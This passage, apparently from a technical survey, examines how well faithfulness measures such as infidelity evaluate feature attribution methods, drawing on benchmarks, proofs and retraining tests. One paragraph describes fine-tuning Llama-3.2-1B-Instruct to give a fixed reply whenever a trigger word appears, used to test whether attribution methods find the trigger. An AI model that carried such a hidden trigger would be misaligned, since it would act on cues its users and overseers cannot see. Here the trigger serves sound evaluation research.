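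The test of this kind most relevant to infidelity uses a network with weights set by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a 17-layer image classifier that finds the most common colour among several coloured patches. Its first part detects each target colour by comparing a pixel's red, green and blue values with fixed numbers, and outputs 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The next part counts the matches for each colour. A final step turns the totals into probabilities, so pixels of one colour lower the probabilities of the others. Every pixel in the patches therefore affects the output, pixels of the same colour affect it equally, and the background has no effect.

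Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well their scores matched these known pixels. They then ranked the same methods with three common measures and calculated the rank correlation between each of these rankings and the first. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-n, which infidelity generalises, removes random sets of n pixels.

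| Measure | Correlation with the true ranking | Same, when the network reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n had the best agreement in both conditions. This is only indirect support for infidelity, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The task also suits additive scores unusually well, because the network mostly counts.

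### Finding a planted feature

Benchmarking the minimisers requires a model that uses known features. One way to get such a model is to plant a feature in the training data, as the bird and frog experiment did with captions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter version, with photographs of birds from pairs of similar species. The researchers assigned labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered every positively labelled image in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A model that does better than chance on new images must be using the alteration.

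Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, about 70 of which exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, almost all of the attribution should fall on the altered region. None of the five methods they tested, which included the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Random scores would have placed about 40% there.

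SHAP and LIME each minimise a form of infidelity, so the result counts against the claim, though not conclusively. Both methods estimate their scores from samples, and Zhou and colleagues didn't report the infidelity of those scores. The share of attribution is also a demanding test because it adds up absolute values, so small errors with opposite signs all count against it, even though they can cancel in a prediction of the output.

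A network trained to detect a watermark can give a negative answer because the watermark is absent, so the reason for the decision is the blank area where it would have been. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, and they point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can hardly create one. Covering the blank area leaves the output unchanged, so an attribution that scores this area zero makes no error there. This failure isn't caused by sampling, and minimising infidelity more precisely wouldn't help unless some perturbations added a watermark.

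They also varied how well the original photographs could predict the labels by changing r, the probability that an image keeps its true label. For a nearly perfect model, the altered region's share of the Shapley values for accuracy should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% when r is 0.5 and 50% when r is 1. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other alterations showed no such trend, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values.

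Random labels matter in this design because without them a network can ignore a planted feature. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two training images, each containing one object in the centre and another near the edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50% when shown only the central objects. An attribution that correctly ignored the central objects would have been scored as wrong on the benchmark.

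The same concern applies to benchmarks made entirely of synthetic data, because the known feature importances describe the function that produced the data, and a network trained on those data may have learned a different one. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, whose data come from known distributions so that researchers can calculate true Shapley values. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares its own explanations with LIME, SHAP and random scores on three XAI-Bench tasks, which use a linear function, a smooth non-linear function and a function with sudden steps.

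### Networks built by hand

Setting the weights by hand removes that doubt. In the colour-counting network, Zhang and colleagues passed an attribution method if its scores had an F₁ of at least 0.5. F₁ combines the share of the attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that it covers. Occlusion, which minimises infidelity when μ removes one feature at a time, passed when it replaced pixels with the background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each channel). It failed when it used pure black, and so did Integrated Gradients.

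The two colours look almost identical, but the network wasn't built to handle black. In the version that reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours, blacking out a background pixel can change the output, and occlusion then gives that pixel a score. The score correctly predicts the effect of blacking out the pixel, although the pixel played no part in the original count. Occlusion has the lowest infidelity for its own perturbations whichever colour it uses, so low infidelity can't show that the baseline colour is right.

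LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into segments, each of which gets a single score. It passed with segments from SAM, a neural network that outlines objects, but not with those from an older algorithm, Felzenszwalb. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a test on one network can show that a method isn't always faithful, but can't prove that it is faithful in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about benchmarks with known answers.

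In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a set of small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or computing AND. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the benchmark's answers. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | AND |
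|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

All four methods recover the weighted sum, as theory predicts for a linear model. On AND, KernelSHAP's error is about 35 times that of Shapley sampling. Both methods estimate the same values, so most of this gap must come from estimation error. A benchmark that included only KernelSHAP would have made Shapley values look far worse than they are.

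The other errors are harder to interpret because the benchmark's answers depend on a choice about how to divide credit among features. Suppose one feature adds a point and a second cancels it. Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first, which gives it a score of −1 and the other feature a score of 1. The correct Shapley values are −½ and ½ because they average over both orders, but the benchmark counts them as errors. When one feature changes another's weight, the benchmark removes the weighted feature first and gives it all the credit. In the AND network, features and outputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. If all ten features are true, making any one of them false lowers the output by 2, but the benchmark's answer is 0.2 per feature. An attribution of 2 for each would have zero infidelity for single removals but a large error on the benchmark.

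Knowing how a model works doesn't always determine one correct attribution. Lee and colleagues give no known answer for more complicated Boolean formulas because they found no suitable baseline. They use infidelity as the default measure for these formulas, so their benchmark relies on infidelity only where there is no known answer to check it against.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed one-character reply whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". The score here is the share of all positive attribution that falls on that word. They tested two versions of the model. They trained one much more aggressively to respond to the word, which made it lose most of its ability to solve maths problems.

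| Method | Aggressively trained version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On the aggressively trained version, removing one feature at a time identified the trigger word perfectly. This is the clearest success for a minimiser in these benchmarks, and the perturbation matched the planted rule, since removing one word is enough to stop the reply. On the milder version, the same method put only 8% of the attribution on the trigger. It may have missed the real cause, or the probability of the reply may also have depended on other words in the prompt. The benchmark can't show which, because the training guarantees only that the trigger produces the reply, and nobody set this model's weights by hand.

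## Do measures of faithfulness agree?

If low infidelity reliably indicated faithfulness, explanations with low infidelity should usually do well on other measures of faithfulness. Two common alternatives, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from research on text classifiers. Both depend on which features an explanation selects, which for an attribution are usually the few with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output after removing the selected features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other features, so lower is better.

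In the loan example, income makes the largest contribution to the applicant's score of 7. Removing income lowers the score by 8, so selecting it gives a comprehensiveness of 8. Income alone scores 8, one point more than the full application, so the sufficiency is −1.

### How rankings can reverse

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, even when both explain the same output. Their proof uses a model with four features, each either present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers it by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features present, the scores are much lower:

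| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |

The proof compares three attributions. For infidelity, μ removes one feature at a time, each with equal probability. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest scores under each attribution.

| Attribution | Features selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
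|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) lists the four falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0, and no other attribution has an infidelity that low. But it is the worst of the three on both other measures.

The measures disagree because the features act jointly. Removing feature 1 lowers the model's score by 12 points when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1. This low score does not affect the infidelity, which uses single removals that always leave three features in place. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on how the model scores pairs, and they use the attribution scores only to pick the top two features. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) therefore has the worst sufficiency, because it keeps features 1 and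 2, and (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2.

The model is fairly ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing every number by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

Infidelity's ranking of the attributions on this model can reverse when features are removed in pairs. Suppose μ removes features 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, with equal probability. With Captum's optional correction for scale, the infidelities of the three attributions, in the order of the table, are 85.2, 27.7 and 8.1. The third attribution, which was the worst for single removals, is now the best, as it is on comprehensiveness. Without the correction, (12, 3, 2, 1) still has the lowest infidelity, but only because the other two attributions have much smaller scores and underestimate every fall in the model's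 output.

### Reliability tests from psychology

The proof shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do on real models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied this with methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images. They used four attribution methods, including SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input, plus an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

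The study's main measure replaces up to 100 pixels in order of their scores and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall is better when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced first, and a smaller fall is better when the lowest-scoring ones are. A second measure replaces single pixels and correlates their scores with the resulting falls, which is sensitivity-n with n = 1. The study didn't include infidelity, but this second measure is the most similar to it of those used.

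Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the examiners' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for the version that replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Leaving out the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on this version, reduced alpha to 0.37. For the single-pixel correlation, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

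A low alpha doesn't prove that a measure is faulty, since one method might explain an image of a frog better and another an image of a truck. The edge detector's results are stronger evidence of a fault. It ranked among the top two methods when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, although it can't be faithful to a network it doesn't use. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this happens because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) reports a similar problem with videos, where some versions of a removal measure gave random maps better scores than maps from real attribution methods.

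The choice of replacement colour also changed which attribution method did best. When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. For each method, the correlation across images between these two versions of the measure was between 0.58 and 0.77. The single-pixel correlation measure agreed much less with the highest-first measure, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.34.

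For SHAP, the fall in probability from replacing the highest-scoring pixels had a correlation of 0.77 with the fall from replacing the lowest-scoring pixels. A large fall is good in the first case and bad in the second, so this high correlation is a sign that the two versions conflict. SHAP tended to do badly by one version on the images where it did well by the other. Perhaps some predictions are fragile, and their probabilities fall whichever pixels one replaces.

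Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they present their results as evidence that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Stability under small changes

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tested ten measures on several networks and four image datasets. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. If the noise is too slight to change the predicted class, a good measure should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. If the noise is severe enough to change the class, the scores should get worse. Both tests are necessary because a measure that returned the same numbers for everything would pass the first.

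Only two of the ten measures concerned faithfulness, and neither was infidelity. One of the two, Faithfulness Correlation, is very similar to infidelity, but it correlates the predicted and actual changes instead of squaring the errors.

Its rankings were barely more stable than random ones. On ImageNet, with three attribution methods to rank, a method kept its place after slight noise about 34% of the time, compared with 33% for random ranking. On MNIST, with six methods, it was 19%, compared with 17%. Pixel-Flipping, which replaces pixels in order of their scores, did better, with about 71% on ImageNet and 30% on MNIST.

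These figures may overstate the problem for infidelity. Hedström and colleagues replaced the pixels with random values, which adds noise that a fixed baseline would avoid. They also point out that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid, because it can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing.

### Real explanations against random ones

Another approach is to test measures on pairs of explanations in which one is almost certainly better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) paired explanations from methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients with random scores for the same words. It used two text classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network, on film reviews and news articles, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. The table shows how often each measure scored the real explanation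 better than the random one.

| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation when removing single words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
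| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure looks far worse than guessing because ties count as failures. It can only return yes or no, and removing one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs are ties.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they performed well with little computation. Even these two failed to favour the real explanation over random scores in about a quarter of the pairs. The comparison may also overstate their performance, since one of the explanation methods scores words by removing them, as the measures do. Distinguishing real explanations from random scores is also an undemanding test, and a measure that passes it may still fail to identify the more faithful of two sensible explanations.

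The best measures can also contradict the weaker ones on individual cases. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation was the worst of four on sufficiency but the best on the share of words that must be removed to change the model's answer. The explanation produced by removing one word at a time had the opposite results.

The study left out infidelity too. Its nearest relative is the correlation for single words, which was less effective than comprehensiveness for both classifiers.

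### Comparisons that include infidelity

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of infidelity, one with square patches and one with noisy baselines, with about a dozen other measures. They computed the measures for 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They conclude that the measures seem to capture different underlying concepts and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another.

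The measures may disagree partly because they test different parts of an attribution. Gevaert and colleagues note that Deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, mainly tests the top of the ranking, while infidelity tests all the scores. An attribution could identify the 50 most important pixels correctly, and so do well on Deletion, but have high infidelity because the thousands of other scores are wrong.

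*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) compares infidelity with three principles for dividing the effects of features that act jointly. On small networks, the methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity, but some methods with low infidelity violated the principles. One would expect this from the AND and OR banks, where several ways of dividing the same point can each minimise infidelity for some μ.

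Iselborn and colleagues made the most direct comparison, and found that infidelity and directed prediction change agreed moderately for every method except LIME. Infidelity is therefore related to at least one other measure of faithfulness, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

### Three interpretations of the disagreement

The implications for infidelity depend on why the measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues take three possible causes from measurement theory in the social sciences. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might share one concept that leaves important details open, with each measure based on a different way of filling them in. Or the measures might all estimate the same quantity imperfectly, so their results differ slightly.

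Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They rewrite eight measures, including infidelity, in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity alters the input with perturbations drawn from μ, takes the squared error of the explanation's prediction for each, and averages the errors. Comprehensiveness uses a single altered input and measures how far the output falls. Each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The measures therefore differ in what they are designed to calculate, not in how accurately they calculate it.

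All eight measures also judge accuracy by checking an explanation against the model's outputs, but they check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without knowing what it claims, and a list of features doesn't make that clear. It could mean that the model depends on those features or that they are enough on their own. Of the three pairs selected in the four-feature model, the model depends most on features 3 and 4, but features 2 and 3 preserve more of the score than either of the other pairs.

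Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that when two attribution methods differ, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods rest on different choices, such as the baseline and the perturbations. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Faithfulness Correlation. It states that any perturbation distribution biases the evaluation, so it treats its scores as evidence of faithfulness only under the image perturbations it used. The decision-tree study is another example, since it tested scores based on training labels as if they predicted output changes.

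The case for rival concepts is stronger than this argument suggests. Shanklin and colleagues' common form includes only measures that use the model's outputs, so any measures that fit it will share a behavioural standard. Mechanistic faithfulness has a different standard, and none of the eight measures could detect that the second bank's loan program estimates an applicant's age. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could define faithfulness by a model's internal computation, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

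Noise clearly matters as well. Some rankings change almost at random after a disturbance too small to alter the prediction, which is hard to explain by saying that the measures test different things. Iselborn and colleagues also found that infidelity estimates from small samples often couldn't distinguish between attribution methods. Hedström and colleagues report that measures of the same property had more similar reliability results than measures of different properties, though the similarity varied greatly between measures. This is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because two measures can be equally noisy and still rank explanations differently.

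Noise can't explain the disagreement in the four-feature proof, however, because all its values are exact. In practice, increasing the number of samples can help separate the two causes, since it should reduce disagreement due to sampling noise but not disagreement between metrics that measure different properties.

The distinction affects what researchers should do when measures conflict. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, and DeepFaith brings ten into one framework for training an explainer. Averaging the measures would give a better estimate if they were noisy readings of one quantity, but if they measure different properties, the average may not measure any of them. In the four-feature example, the attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best average rank, but it gives feature 1 a score of 2 even though removing that feature lowers the output by 12.

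### Choosing a measure for credit denials

The purpose of an explanation might settle any details that faithfulness leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on the notices in which American lenders state their principal reasons for denying credit. A notice doesn't have to say how much each reason mattered, or how it counted against the applicant. Infidelity is stricter than the notice requires, because it penalises errors in the size of a score even when they don't change the order of the reasons.

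Their case is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It combines related features into factors that a notice can list, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The first choice to justify is the reference profile, which serves as the baseline. Nair and colleagues consider several options, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the relevant comparison is with someone who only just qualified. The official interpretation of the rules gives a similar example, comparing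 an applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Congress also intended the notices to help people improve their applications, and applicants learn little about what would have been enough from their distance to an outstanding profile.

The second choice is how to treat factors that act jointly, and the purpose does less to settle it. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (having used most of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Higher log-odds make a denial more likely.

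| Factor | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons based on Shapley values would name missed payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would help more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

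Infidelity doesn't show which column is more faithful, because each column minimises it for a different choice of μ. The first does so when the perturbations correct one factor at a time, and the second does so under Shapley weighting, among attributions that satisfy completeness, so the lender still has to decide which perturbations matter.

The notices help people find errors, which favours scoring each factor by correcting it alone. But if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the OR bank, this rule gives both a score of zero, and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the notices' purpose supports a reference profile near the approval threshold, but that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley values still needs to justify dividing joint effects that way.

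## When perturbed inputs are unlike the training data

Changing one factor in a credit file and leaving the rest alone can produce an applicant unlike any the lender has seen. Masking part of an image nearly always produces an unusual input too, since few photographs contain black squares. Researchers call these off-distribution inputs. Training doesn't determine how a model responds to them, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because information is missing. The infidelity formula includes the whole change, whatever its cause. The explanation with the least infidelity therefore fits that change accurately, but its scores partly describe the model's response to the mask.

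Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". An attribution that minimised infidelity for these masks would have to attribute the tumour diagnosis partly to the irrelevant regions.

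The effect can be large. *F-Fidelity* reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 73% accurate on intact images, 57% with 5% of the pixels blacked out, and 42% with 10% blacked out. Text classifiers were more robust. The accuracy of one that judged film reviews fell only from 82% to 80% with 10% of the words masked.

### A unit that never switched on

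Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, from a payslip (p) and from a tax return (t), in tens of thousands of dollars. The two figures never differ by more than a few thousand dollars. A small neural network learns to return p as the applicant's score, but it also contains the ReLU unit

u = max(0, p − t − 2)

This unit outputs zero unless the payslip figure exceeds the tax return figure by more than $20,000, which never happens in the training data. Ordinary training adjusts a ReLU unit's weights only when an example activates it, so the weight connecting u to the score keeps its random starting value. Three training runs might leave that weight at 0, 2 and −2.

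The table shows the results for an applicant with p = t = 4, when μ sets one of the two figures to zero and each is equally likely to be chosen.

| Network | Original score | Score without payslip | Score without tax return | Least-infidelity explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 0 | 4 | (1, 0) |
| p + 2u | 4 | 0 | 8 | (1, −1) |
| p − 2u | 4 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

All three explanations have zero infidelity. For any real applicant, the networks all calculate the same score in the same way, from the payslip with u switched off. Yet one explanation implies that income on the tax return is irrelevant, another that it counts against the applicant, and the third that it counts as much as income on the payslip. For the network p + 2u, the attribution (1, 0) describes how this applicant's score was calculated, but it has an infidelity of 8 because it predicts no change when the tax return is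 removed, and the score rises by 4.

Small perturbations avoid the problem. If μ changes each figure independently by up to $5,000, u stays off and the least-infidelity explanation is (1, 0) for all three networks. However, this tests the effect of small changes in income rather than the effect of removing it. Removing both figures together also avoids the problem because they stay equal, but then any two scores that add up to 1 have zero infidelity.

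### Real behaviour or an artefact

The network's response to a masked input is real behaviour. If the bank starts accepting forms with the tax-return box left blank, the network p + 2u will overrate those applicants, and an engineer looking for such faults would want to know about this.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this part of the argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The usual objection to masking, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether an output changed because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction. Had the training data made masked inputs familiar, the result would have been a different model.

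Hase and colleagues object that explanations based on off-distribution inputs convey different information from what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, but the model's output on these inputs also depends on the random seed and other settings that nobody meant the explanation to describe. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

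Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing a word means replacing it with a mask symbol, so the word's score is the classifier's output for the word minus its output for the mask. If the classifier gives "pleasant" a 0.9 probability of being positive, the word scores 0.4 if the mask gets 0.5, but −0.05 if the mask gets 0.95. The training data contain no masks, so they don't determine the mask's output.

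Whether this matters depends on the question. An engineer testing how a system handles incomplete forms needs to know how the model responds to masks. Those responses don't help explain why an applicant with two matching income figures scored 4, because u contributed nothing to that score. Sridhar and colleagues point out that they can also help someone conceal discrimination. A dishonest lender could build a model that applies a harmless rule to inputs that look masked and a discriminatory one to real applicants. An explanation fitted to masked inputs could then have low infidelity while mainly reflecting the harmless rule.

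### More realistic replacements

The simplest remedy is to change what replaces the removed features. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained as classifiers. They removed the same words each time, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to the replacement. Substituting the model's mask symbol or stopping the model from attending to the word worked best. Replacing a word's internal vector with zeros was up to 10 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on film reviews. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, although the substitutes produce the most natural sentences, possibly because a plausible wrong word can mislead a classifier more than a missing word does.

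Realistic replacements also have a problem with correlated features. If software removes the payslip figure of 4 and fills it in from the tax return, it puts back the same 4. The same happens when it removes the tax return figure and fills it in from the payslip. Neither removal changes the score, so both figures get a contribution of zero, even though the score depends only on the payslip.

### Retraining after removal

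In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model instead. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the removed features were informative. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores.

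ROAR is still the standard retraining test, but it measures the accuracy of a new model, not the one being explained. For the network that returns p, the attribution (1, 0) is exactly right. ROAR would remove the payslip figures and train a new network, which would learn to use the tax returns instead. Accuracy would hardly change, so the correct explanation would get a poor score.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call the information that survives removal "residual information". Redundant features are one source, but Cai and colleagues emphasise another, the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it leaves those with large negative scores, which can be very informative. A feature can support the correct class and still have a negative score. Suppose some pixels raise a network's raw score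 for "kite" by 1 and its raw scores for all other classes by 2. They lower the probability of "kite", but a retrained network could still use them to recognise a kite.

Cai and colleagues confirmed that ROAR gives strange results. With 90% of the features removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random scores. They therefore keep the highest-scoring features instead and remove the rest, so a good explanation should keep accuracy high. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning. The version that takes the least compute updates only the final layer, which is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original network intact.

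A companion test removes features in order of their absolute scores, so a good explanation should make accuracy fall quickly. The table shows the area between the two tests' accuracy curves, and a larger area is better. STL-10 is another set of photographs, and Swin is a transformer-based image classifier.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
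| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | – | – | – | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to beat the other two methods in the small experiments, and they count the result as support for their tests. This is partly circular, because the tests are supposed to show which method is best. When Integrated Gradients did badly on Swin, they blamed the method and not the tests. One cause they suggest is cancellation between features. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), the output is zero along the whole straight path from a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although removing either one raises the output to 1. This could have happened on Swin, but without a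 known correct explanation, it is hard to tell whether the method or the test failed.

### Training with masked inputs

Hase and colleagues included masked inputs in the original training, so that the model they explained was also the one in use. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it made little difference what replaced the masked words.

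Masked training also changed the results of standard measures. Hase and colleagues searched random selections of words for those that scored best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, the best comprehensiveness they found fell from 56 to 32 points after masked training. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, the best sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. They conclude that the measures are easier to satisfy when masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, so good scores on ordinary models may be inflated.

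Masked training can also change which features a model uses. Suppose the bank adds copies of its applicants with one income figure set to zero and the label unchanged. A network that returns p would fail on the copies without a payslip, so training might produce one that returns max(p, t). For the applicant with two figures of 4, removing either one now leaves the score at 4, so the least-infidelity explanation for single removals is (0, 0), again with zero infidelity. The perturbed inputs now resemble the training data, but the network behaves like the OR bank, and its explanation suggests that income doesn't matter.

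### Fine-tuning a copy

*F-Fidelity* leaves the original model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs. The copy can then score explanations from any number of attribution methods, whereas ROAR trains a new model for each method. The random masks don't depend on any explanation, which avoids information leakage. If ROAR removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and the retrained network can learn to classify the image from the shape of the hole.

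The scoring step also limits how much it removes. By default, it removes a random half of the features that an explanation selects, up to 10% of the input, and repeats this 50 times. If an explanation selects 40% of an image, the step therefore removes 10% of the image instead of 20%. The measure records the average fall in accuracy, then does the same for the features that the explanation didn't select. Masking 10% of the pixels had reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 42%, but after fine-tuning it stayed at 73%.

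To test the measure, its developers added increasing amounts of random noise to heatmaps from established attribution methods, giving a series of explanations from best to worst. They then checked whether each measure recovered that order. The table shows the rank correlations between the two orders when selected pixels were removed from images classified by a ResNet. The signs are reversed so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse order. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM make heatmaps from a network's internal layers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

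| Images and method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

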